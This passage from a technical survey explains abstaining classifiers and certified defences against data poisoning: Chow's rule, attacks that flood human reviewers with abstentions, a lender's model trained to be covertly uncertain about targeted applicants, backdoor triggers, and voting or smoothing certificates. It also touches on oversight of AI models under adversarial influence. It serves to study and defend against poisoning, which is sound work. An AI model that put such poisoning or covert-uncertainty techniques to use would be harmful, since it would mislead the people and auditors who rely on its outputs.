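In Chow's rule, c is a fixed penalty, but in practice a fallback has to handle every input that the classifier leaves unanswered. Lorenz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of fallback. The first is a cruder method, such as a set of hand-written rules. If the classifier abstains on a share a of inputs, the average quality of the answers is (1 − a) times the classifier's quality plus a times the fallback's. The second is a slower and more expensive method, often a person. The average time or money spent per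 input is then the classifier's amount plus a times the fallback's. A person needs seconds for a decision that a network makes in milliseconds, so the fallback can be about a thousand times slower.

In their MNIST results with 0.5 percent poison, the classifier abstains on 91.1 percent of patched images, compared with 11.7 percent without the attack. If one image in ten carries the patch and the others are unaffected, the overall abstention rate rises from 11.7 to about 19.6 percent, which would give human reviewers about two-thirds more work.

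As the queue grows, each further abstention does more harm. Suppose this raises c from 0.2 to 0.3 for the spam filter with four groups of emails. Chow's rule then lowers the threshold to 70 percent, the filter starts answering group C, and its selective risk rises from 5 to 7.6 percent. So an adversary who forces abstentions on some inputs can indirectly cause errors on others.

Causing abstentions may also be the adversary's goal. Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store that scans submissions for malware and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. An attacker who puts a trigger into a widely used software library could overwhelm the reviewers and delay everyone's updates. They also describe a sticker on a traffic sign that makes a self-driving car hand control back to its driver.

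In other cases the classifier's owner benefits from abstentions. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender makes its model uncertain about those people and sends them into a long review, which discourages them and leaves few rejections for a regulator to notice.

To test the idea, Rabanser and colleagues trained a network to sort photographs into 20 categories and made it uncertain only about willows, one of five kinds of tree in the "trees" category. For willows, the training aimed for a probability of about 19 percent for the correct category and 4 percent for each of the others. The correct category still ranked first, but with confidence far below any sensible threshold. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 83.98 to 83.92 percent, so checking accuracy alone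 would have missed the manipulation. The manipulation also worked on loan data, where it targeted people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home-improvement loan.

An auditor can detect this attack by comparing the network's confidence with its accuracy. The network classified 92 percent of the willows correctly, but its confidence was only 19 percent. However, the auditor's test data must include enough of the targeted group, and a mismatch can also have innocent causes. This attack works through the training objective. Rabanser and colleagues expect that an attack through corrupted training data could have a similar effect, but would be harder to tune and might reduce accuracy.

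Whether to penalize an abstention on the adversary's input depends on the application. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) penalizes every mistake, but penalizes abstentions only on ordinary inputs. That makes sense if the system can discard a malicious input, but not if a person has to review it.

A related question arises in scalable oversight, which means rewarding the right behaviour in AI systems even when people can't efficiently judge it themselves, for example by having AI models argue opposing sides in front of a judge. In *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of its Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks whether an oversight method can abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee bounded regret. Regret here is the user's loss compared with the best available way of answering. AISI knows of no prior work on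 the question. It is interested partly because an adversarial setting might influence the overseeing model too.

If the overseer knew the true probabilities, Chow's rule would keep the expected loss on each question to at most c. Under adversarial influence, a confident wrong answer can incur a loss of 1. Abstaining on every question would restore the limit of c, but regret would keep growing with each question the overseer could have answered safely.

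AISI also points out that abstaining removes difficult cases from the training data. Active learning can keep them in by asking people to label the inputs about which the model is least certain, but an adversary can exploit this as well. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports a clean-label backdoor attack on active learning, with 0.5 percent poison in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The "poisoned selection rate" reached 81 percent by round 15 when the model selected the inputs with the most evenly spread probabilities, but stayed below 12 percent when it selected inputs at random.

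## Labels certified correct up to a stated amount of corruption

Chow's rule abstains when an estimated probability is too low, and an adversary who writes part of the training data can change that estimate. Instead of using probabilities, another kind of abstaining classifier keeps every rule that could still be true and gives a label only when all of those rules give the same one.

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, studied this approach for clean data. They call a learner reliable if the program it produces answers "yes" only on positive inputs and "no" only on negative ones. A program that always answers "I don't know" passes that test, so they also require the learner to be useful. With probability at least 1 − δ, its program must answer "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

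Rivest and Sloan needed reliability because they wanted to teach complicated rules in stages. One of their examples is the US tax authority's definition of a dependent, which a teacher can break into parts such as "my child or my parent" and "under 19 or in college". Each lesson covers one part and builds on the earlier ones, so a learner that got an early part slightly wrong would carry its errors forward. Their learner keeps every formula for a part that fits the examples it has seen. In later lessons, it skips any example on which those formulas disagree. The true formula is always among them, so when they all agree, their answer is right.

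Predicting only when all the rules that fit the data agree can require much more data than picking one of them. With K rules, the simplest way to keep the share of inputs on which the learner abstains to at most ε is to collect enough data that every rule that fits has an error of at most ε/K. This takes K times as many examples as ordinary learning. For a thousand rules, ε = 5% and δ = 1%, that is about 230,000 examples instead of 230. Thresholds need far fewer, because the thresholds that fit clean data disagree only between the largest negative and the smallest positive example.

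El-Yaniv and Wiener analysed the same kind of classifier under the name perfect selective classification. If the data are clean and the true rule is in the hypothesis class, it never makes a mistake on an input it labels. It also labels as many inputs as possible without risking a mistake, because when two rules that fit the data disagree on an input, either could be the true one.

Corrupted data can make this classifier give a wrong label or no label. If an adversary relabels 11 and 12 as negative in the twenty-point example, every threshold that fits the data labels 11.5 negative, and so does the classifier, although the true label is positive. If the adversary relabels 5 as positive instead, no threshold fits all twenty examples, so the classifier has no rules to compare and cannot label any point.

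### Forcing each label in turn

Balcan and colleagues solve this by also keeping rules that make a few mistakes. If the adversary corrupted at most k training examples, the true rule makes at most k mistakes on the training set, because it agrees with every genuine example. So if all the rules with at most k mistakes give an input the same label, that label is right. Their robustly-reliable learner finds the largest k for which these rules agree, and returns the label along with k as a share of the training set.

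For a test input x, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Find ε₀, the lowest training error of any rule in the class that labels x negative.
2. Find ε₁, the lowest training error of any rule in the class that labels x positive.
3. If ε₀ and ε₁ are equal, abstain by returning a budget of −1.
4. Otherwise, return the label with the lower error, and certify it up to a budget of max(ε₀, ε₁) − 1/m.

The last step subtracts 1/m, the weight of one example, because the certified amount of corruption must stay below the amount at which a rule that gives x the other label could be the true one. For example, if every rule that labels x negative makes at least three mistakes, none of them can be the true rule when the adversary has corrupted only two examples.

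Any program that minimises training error can carry out the first two steps. To force a label on the test input x, the learner adds m + 1 copies of x with that label to the training set, where m is the number of original examples. A rule that gives x the other label then makes at least m + 1 mistakes, while a rule that gives x the forced label makes at most m, so the program picks a rule with the forced label. The learner has to train twice for every input it labels, but it doesn't need an estimate of the amount of corruption.

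### The twenty-point example under attack

In the twenty-point example, points 1 to 10 are negative, points 11 to 20 are positive, and the true threshold is 10.5. The table gives the algorithm's answers on the clean data and after an adversary relabels points 11 and 12 as negative. It lists each budget as a number of examples, where one example is 5 percent of the training set.

| Test input | True label | Fewest mistakes on clean data if x is negative, positive | Answer on clean data | Fewest mistakes after the attack if x is negative, positive | Answer after the attack |
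|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | Negative | 0, 1 | Negative, budget 0 | 0, 3 | Negative, budget 2 |
| 10.7 | Positive | 0, 0 | Abstains | 0, 2 | Negative, budget 1 |
| 11.5 | Positive | 1, 0 | Positive, budget 0 | 0, 1 | Negative, budget 0 |
| 12.5 | Positive | 2, 0 | Positive, budget 1 | 0, 0 | Abstains |
| 13.5 | Positive | 3, 0 | Positive, budget 2 | 1, 0 | Positive, budget 0 |
| 15.5 | Positive | 5, 0 | Positive, budget 4 | 3, 0 | Positive, budget 2 |

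On clean data, for example, any threshold that labels 12.5 negative mislabels the examples at 11 and 12. Such a threshold could be correct only if both examples were corrupted, so the positive label for 12.5 is certified correct if at most one example is corrupted.

After the adversary corrupts two examples, the learner gives wrong labels to 10.7 and 11.5. Neither error breaks a guarantee, because the label for 10.7 is certified correct only if at most one example was corrupted, and the label for 11.5 only if none were.

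The same holds for any attack. If the learner's label is wrong, the true rule is one of the rules that give x the other label. Each of those rules makes at least one more mistake than the certified budget, and the true rule makes no more mistakes than there are corrupted examples. A wrong label therefore has a budget smaller than the number of corrupted examples. A user who thinks two corrupted examples are possible should rely only on labels with a budget of at least two. After the attack, those are the labels of 9.5 and 15.5, and both are right.

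We can't tell from the budgets whether an attack took place, since the attacked data could also be clean data labeled by the threshold 12.5. The attack even raised the budget of 9.5, because a threshold that makes 9.5 positive now also contradicts the false labels of 11 and 12.

### How much any learner can certify

The input 13.5 had a budget of two on the clean data, but an adversary reduced it to zero with two corruptions. A user planning for attacks needs to know which inputs keep a budget of at least k whichever k corruptions the adversary makes. Balcan and colleagues show that these are exactly the inputs on which all rules close to the true rule agree. A rule is close if it disagrees with the true rule on at most 2k of the m clean training inputs, which is a share of 2η, where η = k/m.

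To see why those inputs keep their certificates, suppose that an attack on k examples leaves x with a budget below k. Then the rules with at most k mistakes on the corrupted data do not all agree on x. The true rule is one of them, so some other rule h has at most k mistakes and gives x a different label. Undoing the attack changes at most k examples, so h makes at most 2k mistakes on the clean data and is therefore a close rule that disagrees with the true rule on x. If no such rule exists, no attack on k examples can bring the budget of x below k.

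No learner with the same guarantee can certify any other input against k relabellings. Suppose a close rule h disagrees with the true rule on x. The two rules disagree on at most 2k training inputs, so an adversary with k relabellings can produce the same training set whichever of them is true, just as with the thresholds 10.5 and 14.5 earlier. Any learner that gives x a label with a budget of k or more is wrong in one of those two cases, so its certificates are not always valid.

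This attack only changes labels, whereas the first half of the proof covers an adversary who can replace whole examples. Letting the adversary replace inputs as well as labels therefore doesn't shrink the protected region.

In the twenty-point example with a budget of two, every threshold that disagrees with 10.5 on at most four examples is a close rule. These thresholds run from 6 to 15, so inputs up to 6 and from 15 upwards stay protected, including 12 of the twenty training inputs. With each further corruption, four more training inputs lose protection. With five corrupted examples, a quarter of the data, no input keeps its certificate under every attack.

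A user can't calculate this region exactly without the clean data, but Balcan and colleagues also prove a bound that the user can calculate. If all rules that make at most 3k mistakes on the observed data agree on an input, that input belongs to the protected region. This holds because a close rule makes at most 2k mistakes on the clean data, and the attack can add at most k more. After the attack on 11 and 12, the inputs up to 6 and from 19 upwards are safe against two corruptions by this bound. They include 8 of the 12 protected training inputs.

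Balcan and colleagues suggest using the bound in federated learning, where many machines train a shared model, each on its own data. If an adversary controls machines holding a known share of the data and can trigger retraining, the operator can check whether the learner might start abstaining too often. The operator could then collect more data or secure more machines before deploying the model.

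Allowing a small chance of invalid certificates doesn't help much. If certificates may be invalid for a share γ of training sets, the expected share of protected inputs can rise by at most about 2γ, given enough data.

### From thresholds to linear classifiers

The share of inputs whose labels a learner can certify depends on where the rules close to the true one disagree with it. If inputs are spread evenly, thresholds that disagree with the true one on at most a share r of inputs do so only near the boundary, and all their disagreements together cover at most a share 2r. In other classes, the disagreements can cover far more of the inputs, so fewer labels can be certified, even if the VC dimension is 1, as it is for thresholds.

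Suppose there are a thousand equally common inputs, the true rule labels them all negative, and the class also contains every rule that labels exactly one of them positive. Each of these other rules differs from the true rule on only 0.1 percent of inputs, but for every input, one of them gives the opposite label. An adversary can make the label of any one input uncertain by relabelling half of its copies in the training data, which means changing about one training example in 2,000.

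The disagreement coefficient measures this effect. It is the share of inputs on which at least one rule within distance r of the true rule disagrees with the true rule, divided by r, for the r that makes this ratio largest. It is 2 for the thresholds and 1,000 for the rules with one positive input. Multiplying it by 2η + ε, where ε is a small term for sampling error, gives an upper bound on the share of inputs that lose their protection.

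For inputs spread uniformly over a ball in d dimensions and linear classifiers whose boundary passes through its centre, the coefficient is at most π√d. If d = 9, the adversary corrupts 1 percent of the data and ε is 0.1 percent, the bound is π × 3 × 0.021, or just under 20 percent, so the learner can certify over 80 percent of inputs. The guarantee falls to 34 percent in 100 dimensions and to nothing from about 230. The number of training examples needed grows as d/ε², so for nine dimensions and ε = 0.1 percent it is on the order of ten million.

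These figures assume that the learner can find the linear classifier with the fewest training mistakes, but no efficient general method is available for that when some labels are wrong. Balcan and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm for linear classifiers that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size. It works against malicious noise, but the clean inputs must follow an isotropic log-concave distribution, such as the standard normal. These distributions have mean zero, equal spread in every direction and a density whose logarithm is concave.

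The algorithm first runs a noise-tolerant learner by Awasthi, Balcan and Long, which finds a linear classifier with error at most a constant times η. Under these distributions, the boundary of a low-error classifier is tilted only slightly from that of the true rule. Such a tilt can change an input's label only if the input lies near the boundary or very far from the centre. The algorithm certifies all other inputs at level η, without retraining for each one. The share of inputs it leaves uncertified is of order √d·η, up to logarithmic factors.

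That is close to the best possible. Against malicious noise, Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can protect inputs on which rules within about η/(1 − η) of the truth disagree. This radius, which also appears in Kearns and Li's bound, is smaller than 2η because a malicious adversary can't choose which genuine examples to remove. The efficient algorithm matches this limit only up to constants that depend on the distribution, so a user can't work out from the theorem what share of inputs will be protected in a particular case. The user also has to choose η beforehand, and the algorithm has a small probability of failing on an unlucky training set.

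A learner can also use fewer labels through active learning, in which it sees all the training inputs but must request each label. Balcan and colleagues' version goes through the inputs in order and requests a label only if the rules with at most k mistakes so far predict different labels for that input. In the twenty-point example with k = 1, suppose the first four inputs are 5, 6, 15 and 16, and their labels are correct. Every threshold below 5 now makes two mistakes, as does every threshold from 16 upwards. The learner therefore doesn't need labels for 1 to 4 or 17 to 20.

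The guarantee covers the same inputs as when the learner reads every label. But the adversary can predict which labels the learner will request and use its whole corruption budget on them, so every requested label could be false until that budget runs out. The learner therefore needs far fewer labels only when the corrupted share is small.

### When the true rule is outside the class

All these certificates assume that the hypothesis class contains the true rule. If the true rule is "positive between 10.5 and 20.5", a learner that considers only thresholds wrongly labels the point 25 positive, even when trained on clean data. It also certifies this label as correct for up to nine corrupted examples, or 45 percent of the data, because any threshold that labels 25 negative mislabels all ten positive examples.

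A larger class makes this less likely but reduces the budgets. If the learner considers all rules of the form "positive between s and t", it abstains on 25. However, the budget for the point 18.5 on clean data falls from seven examples to one, because a rule can now end the positive range at 18.2 and label 18.5 negative while mislabeling only 19 and 20.

Balcan and colleagues also extend the method to the agnostic case, where even the best rule in the class makes some mistakes on clean data. The user must supply ν, the share of mistakes to tolerate. The learner certifies a label at level η only if all rules with a training error of at most η + ν agree on it. If the user tolerates one mistake in twenty, every budget in the original example falls by one. The budget for the input 13.5 falls from two to one, the budget for 12.5 falls from one to zero, and the learner abstains on 11.5.

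The matching bound still holds, but the protected inputs are now those on which all rules with a clean error of at most 2η + ν agree. The guarantee is only that the label agrees with every rule in the class whose error on the clean training data is at most ν. A label can meet this guarantee and still be wrong, as the threshold learner's label for 25 does.

### Very flexible classes

Adding more rules to the class eventually makes the learner useless. If the class contains every possible rule, the learner can give a new input either label without making any training mistakes, so it abstains on every input outside the training set. The same happens with any model flexible enough to fit the data with either label on the test input.

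Blum and Saless (2025), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, certify labels by ranking rules by complexity. The user chooses a corruption budget of b examples and a measure of how complicated or unnatural a rule is. For each input, the learner returns a label and two complexity levels, c_low and c_high. Here c_low is the complexity of the simplest rule that gives that label and makes at most b mistakes on the training data, and c_high is the same quantity for rules that give a different label. The label is correct if the adversary corrupted at most b examples and the true rule's complexity is below c_high. The learner abstains if c_high is no greater than c_low.

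Complexity can mean, for example, the number of times the label changes along the number line. A threshold has complexity 1, and a range such as "positive between 10.5 and 20.5" has complexity 2. On the clean twenty examples with b = 2, the learner labels 13.5 positive with levels 1 and 3. A classifier that labels 13.5 negative must either have a small negative gap around it, which means three label changes, or make more than two mistakes.

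For 25, with b = 0, the learner returns "positive" with levels 1 and 2. The label is wrong if the true rule is the range from 10.5 to 20.5, but that rule has complexity 2, and the guarantee covers only rules of complexity below 2. The user can see how simple the true rule must be for the label to be guaranteed correct, which the threshold learner's budget of nine did not show. The data can't confirm that the true rule is that simple, so the user still has to judge what complexity is plausible.

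Unlike in the original format, the label may also depend on b. Blum and Saless give an example in which seven labels must be changed to fit the data without mistakes. As b rises from 0 to 5, the learner keeps answering "positive", but c_high falls from 9 to 2. At b = 6 it abstains, and at b = 7 it answers "negative". A user who overestimates the corruption can get the opposite answer as well as a weaker guarantee.

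Blum and Saless prove that their learner is optimal for every complexity level at once. For a given level c, it certifies exactly the inputs whose label is the same under all rules of complexity at most c that make at most b mistakes on the training data, and no learner with the same guarantee can certify any others. Their adversary can only add examples, which cannot reduce a rule's mistakes on the clean data, so the certified region is smallest when the adversary adds nothing. An input therefore stays certified if every rule that gives it the other label makes more than b mistakes on the clean data, whereas protection against relabelling requires more than 2b. With two additions, 13.5 keeps its certificate for rules of complexity 1, although two relabellings could remove it.

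They also show that if the true rule has c changes of label, not too close together, then about (b + 1)c/ε clean examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for the learner to certify all but a share ε of inputs. With that many examples, more than b fall just to the left of each change and more than b just to the right. A rule with at most b mistakes must then get at least one example right on each side, so it must change label near every true change. If it has only c changes in total, it can't have any elsewhere, so it agrees with the true rule on all inputs away from those changes.

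One of the other complexity measures that use distance is the local margin, under which a rule is more complex the closer the test input lies to a point where the rule changes its label. For each possible label, the learner finds the distance to the (b + 1)-th nearest training example with a different label, then picks the label for which this distance is largest. On the clean twenty examples with b = 0, the nearest negative example to 10.7 is 0.7 away and the nearest positive one is 0.3 away, so the learner outputs "positive". This label is correct, but the guarantee doesn't cover it, because the true boundary is only 0.2 away and the guarantee requires it to be more than 0.3 away. The original learner abstains on this input, so the new learner provides more labels, but its guarantee doesn't cover some of them.

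Blum and Saless also address computing time, since retraining for every test input is impractical. If the measure of complexity is the number of label changes along a line, their algorithm prepares tables during training that list the simplest rules for the data to the left and right of each point. It can then process a new input in time proportional to b. For the local margin, it only has to compute distances.

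The amount of computation needed depends heavily on the measure of simplicity. Under the global margin, a rule is simpler if its boundary stays far from all the training examples as well as the test input. An efficient algorithm exists for two labels, but Blum and Saless prove that the problem is NP-hard for three or more, so no efficient algorithm exists unless a widely held conjecture is false. They acknowledge that computing their guarantees can take a very long time in general.

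### Altered test inputs and new populations

An adversary may change the test input instead of the training data. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to this case, assuming clean training data. The learner returns a label with a reliability radius, the distance the adversary can move the input without making the label wrong.

A label's correctness depends on whether the learner should label the altered input or recover the label of the original. If it should label the altered input, any label on which all the fitting rules agree is safe at any distance, because it is correct for the input the learner sees. If it should recover the original label, every input that could have been the original must also have that label. On the clean twenty examples, all the fitting thresholds label inputs from 11 upwards positive. The learner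 can therefore label 13.5 positive with a radius of 2.5, since any original less than 2.5 away lies above 11.

Sometimes only one group has a reason to alter its inputs. For example, a loan applicant whom the lender would approve has no need to change the application. If the learner is sure that an application deserves a refusal, the original must have deserved one too, however much the applicant changed it. An approval can still be certified only up to some radius, because the applicant may have altered a bad application so that the learner approves it.

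An adversary could also move an input to a place where the learner abstains. Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues bound how often this can happen for linear classifiers with isotropic log-concave inputs. If the adversary can move inputs by up to η₁, the learner recovers the original label with a radius of at least η₂ under every attack for a share of inputs that is at least 1 − 2(η₁ + η₂), minus a term that shrinks as the training set grows.

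Their other extension covers distribution shift, where the test inputs come from a different population than the training inputs. Each certificate is for one input, so it remains valid wherever that input came from, as long as the same true rule applies. But the number of certified inputs can change a great deal. In the twenty-point example with clean data, test inputs between 100 and 200 would all get certified labels, while those strictly between 10 and 11 would all get abstentions.

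Balcan and colleagues predict the change with a modified disagreement coefficient, which measures distances between rules on the training population and disputed inputs on the test population. This works even when the two populations share no inputs, but the assumption about the true rule matters most in that case, because a threshold and a range may agree on every training input and disagree on every new one.

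Balcan and colleagues leave open how to implement their learner efficiently for neural networks. Even with a faster algorithm, the learner would have to abstain if the networks were flexible enough to fit the training data with either label on a new input. To avoid abstaining, it would also need a justified limit on how complex the true rule can be.

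## Labels certified unchanged by votes among separately trained models

Certificates of correctness are hard to obtain for very flexible models such as neural networks. Certificates of stability are easier to obtain because they concern only the label that one training method gives, not every rule in a class. Researchers most often obtain them by training many networks on separate parts of the data and having the networks vote on the label.

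### How the vote limits an adversary

The standard version comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. It has four steps:

1. Split the training set into k parts with a hash function, a fixed formula that turns each example into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder as the number of the part.
2. Train one model on each part.
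3. Show the test input to all k models and return the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, a fixed order decides.
4. Subtract the runner-up's votes from the winner's, and subtract one more if the runner-up would win a tie. Half of the result, rounded down, is the certified budget.

An added example goes into only one part, so it can change only one model and one vote. An example's part depends only on the example itself, because otherwise an addition could move other examples between parts and could change more than one vote. Training must also produce the same model every time it runs on the same part, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seed.

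Suppose 50 models classify a photograph, and 31 vote for "cat", 14 for "dog" and 5 for "fox". The gap between the top two is 17, so the certified budget is 8. At worst, each added example moves one vote from "cat" to "dog". After eight additions, "cat" still wins by 23 to 22, but a ninth would make "dog" win by 23 to 22.

Removing an example also changes only one part. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the old example may be in one part and the new one in another, so the label withstands only four replacements. Relabelling an example counts as one change if the hash ignores labels and two otherwise.

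The certificate remains valid if the data are already corrupted. If the adversary added at most eight examples, removing them gives the clean data. The certificate covers that change too, so the clean data would also have produced "cat".

### Abstaining when the budget is too small

The user can turn the vote into an abstaining classifier by choosing a number b and letting the classifier answer only when the certified budget is at least b. If the adversary adds at most b examples, every label the classifier gives is the one that would have won the vote on clean data.

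The adversary may still be able to force an abstention. With b = 4, four additions can change the vote to 27 for "cat" against 18, which leaves a budget of four, so the classifier still answers. A fifth makes it 26 to 19, which leaves a budget of three, so the classifier abstains. In general, an adversary with b additions cannot force an abstention if the budget on clean data is at least 2b. The budget cannot exceed k/2, so a classifier with 50 models and b above 25 always abstains.

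The adversary can also turn some abstentions into wrong answers. Suppose the animal is a dog, but on clean data "cat" gets 24 votes, "dog" 21 and "fox" 5. The budget is one, so with b = 4 the classifier abstains. Four added examples can move four votes from "dog" to "cat", which then leads by 28 to 17. The budget is now five, so the classifier answers "cat". The certificate is still valid because the winner of the vote hasn't changed.

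### When a stable label is correct

A label can be stable and still wrong, as with the learner that always outputs "negative". Sensible models can also agree on a wrong label. Suppose the learner splits the twenty examples into five parts by their remainder after division by 5, such as 1, 6, 11 and 16. Each model puts its threshold halfway between its largest negative and smallest positive example, which gives thresholds of 8.5, 9.5, 10.5, 11.5 and 12.5. All five models label both 13.5 and 25 positive, each with a budget of two. If the true rule is "positive between 10.5 and 20.5", the label for 13.5 is right but the label for 25 is wrong.

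A stable label is correct under one further assumption, that the same vote among models trained on clean data would label that input correctly. This assumption concerns how well a particular training method works on a particular input, whereas robustly-reliable learners assume that the hypothesis class contains the true rule.

Nobody can check the assumption for an input whose label is unknown, but researchers can use trusted test data to measure how often it holds. They therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs whose label is both correct and stable at a given budget. The learner that always answers "negative" scores 50 percent on the twenty points, even though its labels never change. High certified accuracy doesn't protect against an adversary who picks a test input that the clean vote gets wrong.

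The same assumption determines whether the vote protects against backdoors. The certificate applies to any input, including one with a trigger, but the budget must be calculated from the votes on that input, not from those on the original without the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore counts backdoors as covered only if the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

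### Measured budgets and lost accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested the vote on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. The table gives some of their results. The median budget is the budget at which certified accuracy is 50 percent.

| Data and training examples | What the adversary can do | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
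| MNIST, 60,000 | Add or remove examples | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| | | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | Add or remove examples | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| | | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| | | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 | Add or remove examples | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| | | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | Change labels only | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
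| | | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 | Change labels only | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

More parts raise the highest possible budget but leave each model with less data. On MNIST the vote makes up for this. With 3,000 parts, each model trains on about twenty digits and is wrong half the time, but the vote is right 93 percent of the time. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are harder to classify. The median budget there is nine additions, or 0.018 percent of the training set, with 50 parts, and it falls as parts are added. With 1,000 parts, the vote is right on less than half of the test images, so no budget reaches 50 percent certified accuracy.

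The budgets are much larger if the adversary can change only labels. The training images are then trustworthy, so all the models can share features that a network learned from the whole unlabelled collection, and each model needs only a few labels to learn the rest. This explains the rise from 9 to 392 on CIFAR-10, but the certificate no longer covers an adversary who can add images.

### Finite Aggregation, Run-Off Election and the Lethal Dose Conjecture

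In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi changed how the data is split. Their method, Finite Aggregation, cuts the data into smaller pieces, trains each model on several pieces and uses each piece for several models. A corrupted example still reaches the same share of the models, but the adversary has less choice about which ones. Some of the models it reaches may already vote for the runner-up, so the adversary gains nothing by controlling them.

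Run-Off Election, which Rezaei and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead changes the vote by adding a second round between the two leading labels, in which every model picks the one it scores higher. If the five models that voted for "fox" all prefer "cat" to "dog", "cat" wins the second round by 36 to 14. The adversary would have to change at least 11 votes to reverse that result, compared with nine in the simple vote. The certificate must also allow for attacks that change which labels reach the second round, so the budget may be lower.

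*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), also by Wang, Levine and Feizi, examines how much further such improvements could go. They conjecture that if the best learner needs n clean examples to label an input accurately, the maximum number of corrupted examples that a training set of N examples can tolerate is proportional to N/n.

This resembles the earlier argument about rare inputs. Suppose a learner needs about n examples because only one in n is relevant to the test input. A set of N examples then contains about N/n relevant ones, and an adversary who controls that many can outweigh them. A vote comes close to this limit. If 1,000 photographs are enough to train an accurate model, 50,000 are enough for 50 such models, and their vote can withstand up to 25 photographs added by the adversary.

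If the conjecture is true, both the simple vote and Finite Aggregation are optimal up to a constant factor when their models use the most data-efficient learner. Large gains would then have to come from models that learn from fewer examples. The label-changing results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this, because shared features reduce the number of labels each model needs.

### Fewer parts, or none

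The certificates above assume that a single corrupted example gives the adversary full control of a model. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many changed training labels each model withstands. If it takes at least three changed labels to switch the vote of any of the 50 models, the adversary must change at least 27 to switch nine votes. The predicted label "cat" then withstands 26 changes instead of 8.

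This calculation is possible for extremely wide neural networks. As the width grows without limit, a trained network's answer depends on a fixed measure of similarity between the test input and each training example. With a strong enough penalty on complicated solutions, the answer becomes a vote among the training labels, weighted by similarity. The adversary's best attack is to change the labels with the largest weights first.

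For example, suppose three positive examples have weights 5, 4 and 4, and one negative example has weight 2. The total is +11, so the network predicts "positive". Changing the label of the example with weight 5 reduces the total to +1, and also changing the label of one with weight 4 reduces it to −7. Changing any one label therefore cannot change the prediction.

With this method, splitting the data can weaken the guarantee. In one setting on CIFAR-10, the median budget was 219 changed labels with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000 parts. On MNIST, it was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200 parts. A single network trained on all the CIFAR-10 labels kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 changes, or 2 percent of the labels, whereas Levine and Feizi's method certified nothing beyond 500.

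These comparisons hold for the same kind of base model. The median of 219 is still well below the 392 that Levine and Feizi obtained with 1,000 parts and a different model, even though Mohgaonkar and colleagues take the median only over correctly classified images. Their certificates are also exact only for infinitely wide networks. A real network's outputs differ from those of an infinitely wide one, but less so as the network gets wider.

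Some data can barely be split among models. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as research papers linked by citations. Such graphs often have few labels, so a simple split leaves each model with too little to learn from. An improved method brings ordinary accuracy back to 70 to 80 percent. But if the adversary can change both labels and links, the data can be split into only about ten parts, and hardly any prediction withstands even one change.

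### Random samples and random noise

Randomized smoothing trains many models on randomly altered versions of the training set and returns their most common answer. In the simplest version, called bagging, each model trains on a random sample of the training set.

Suppose each sample contains 100 examples drawn from 60,000, and the adversary has replaced 60 of them. A sample contains none of those 60 with probability 0.999^100, or about 90.5 percent. The adversary can therefore influence at most 9.5 percent of the votes on average. If the winning label leads by more than 19 percentage points, changing those votes can't change the result.

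This calculation treats every sample that contains a corrupted example as lost. If the adversary can change each image only slightly, adding random noise to the training images can save some of these samples, because the noise makes an altered image hard to distinguish from the original. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines sampling with noise on the training inputs, the labels and the test input.

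An f-divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here one distribution describes the noisy samples from the clean data, and the other those from the corrupted data. If the two are close, the models' votes can't differ much. To bound the distance, Rose and Oprea take each possible number of corrupted examples in a sample, multiply its probability by the largest distance it can cause, and add the results.

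In the bagging example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel and the adversary can move each corrupted image by a distance of at most 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is enough to turn one black pixel white. Measured by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, a sample with one corrupted image now counts as 0.68 instead of 1. The adversary's total influence falls from 9.5 to about 6.6 percent, so a lead of just over 13 points is enough to certify the label. But noise also makes the models less accurate, which can reduce the lead.

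The same calculation covers backdoors if the trigger changes the test image by no more than a fixed distance. Rose and Oprea report certified accuracy above 45 percent for telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, with 2 percent of the training images corrupted and a distance limit of 1. An earlier method that adds noise to the whole training set without sampling certifies nothing useful when more than 0.5 percent of the images are corrupted.

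These gains depend on the adversary making small changes. On MNIST, allowing a distance of 2 per training image makes the certificate almost as weak as that of plain bagging, which allows any change. Adding noise to the labels helped only in two-class tasks. The method also requires thousands of models (10,000 for MNIST in these experiments). Its certificates hold with 99.9 percent confidence because the vote shares are estimates. The certificates cover replaced examples but not added or removed ones.

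### Bounds on the training process

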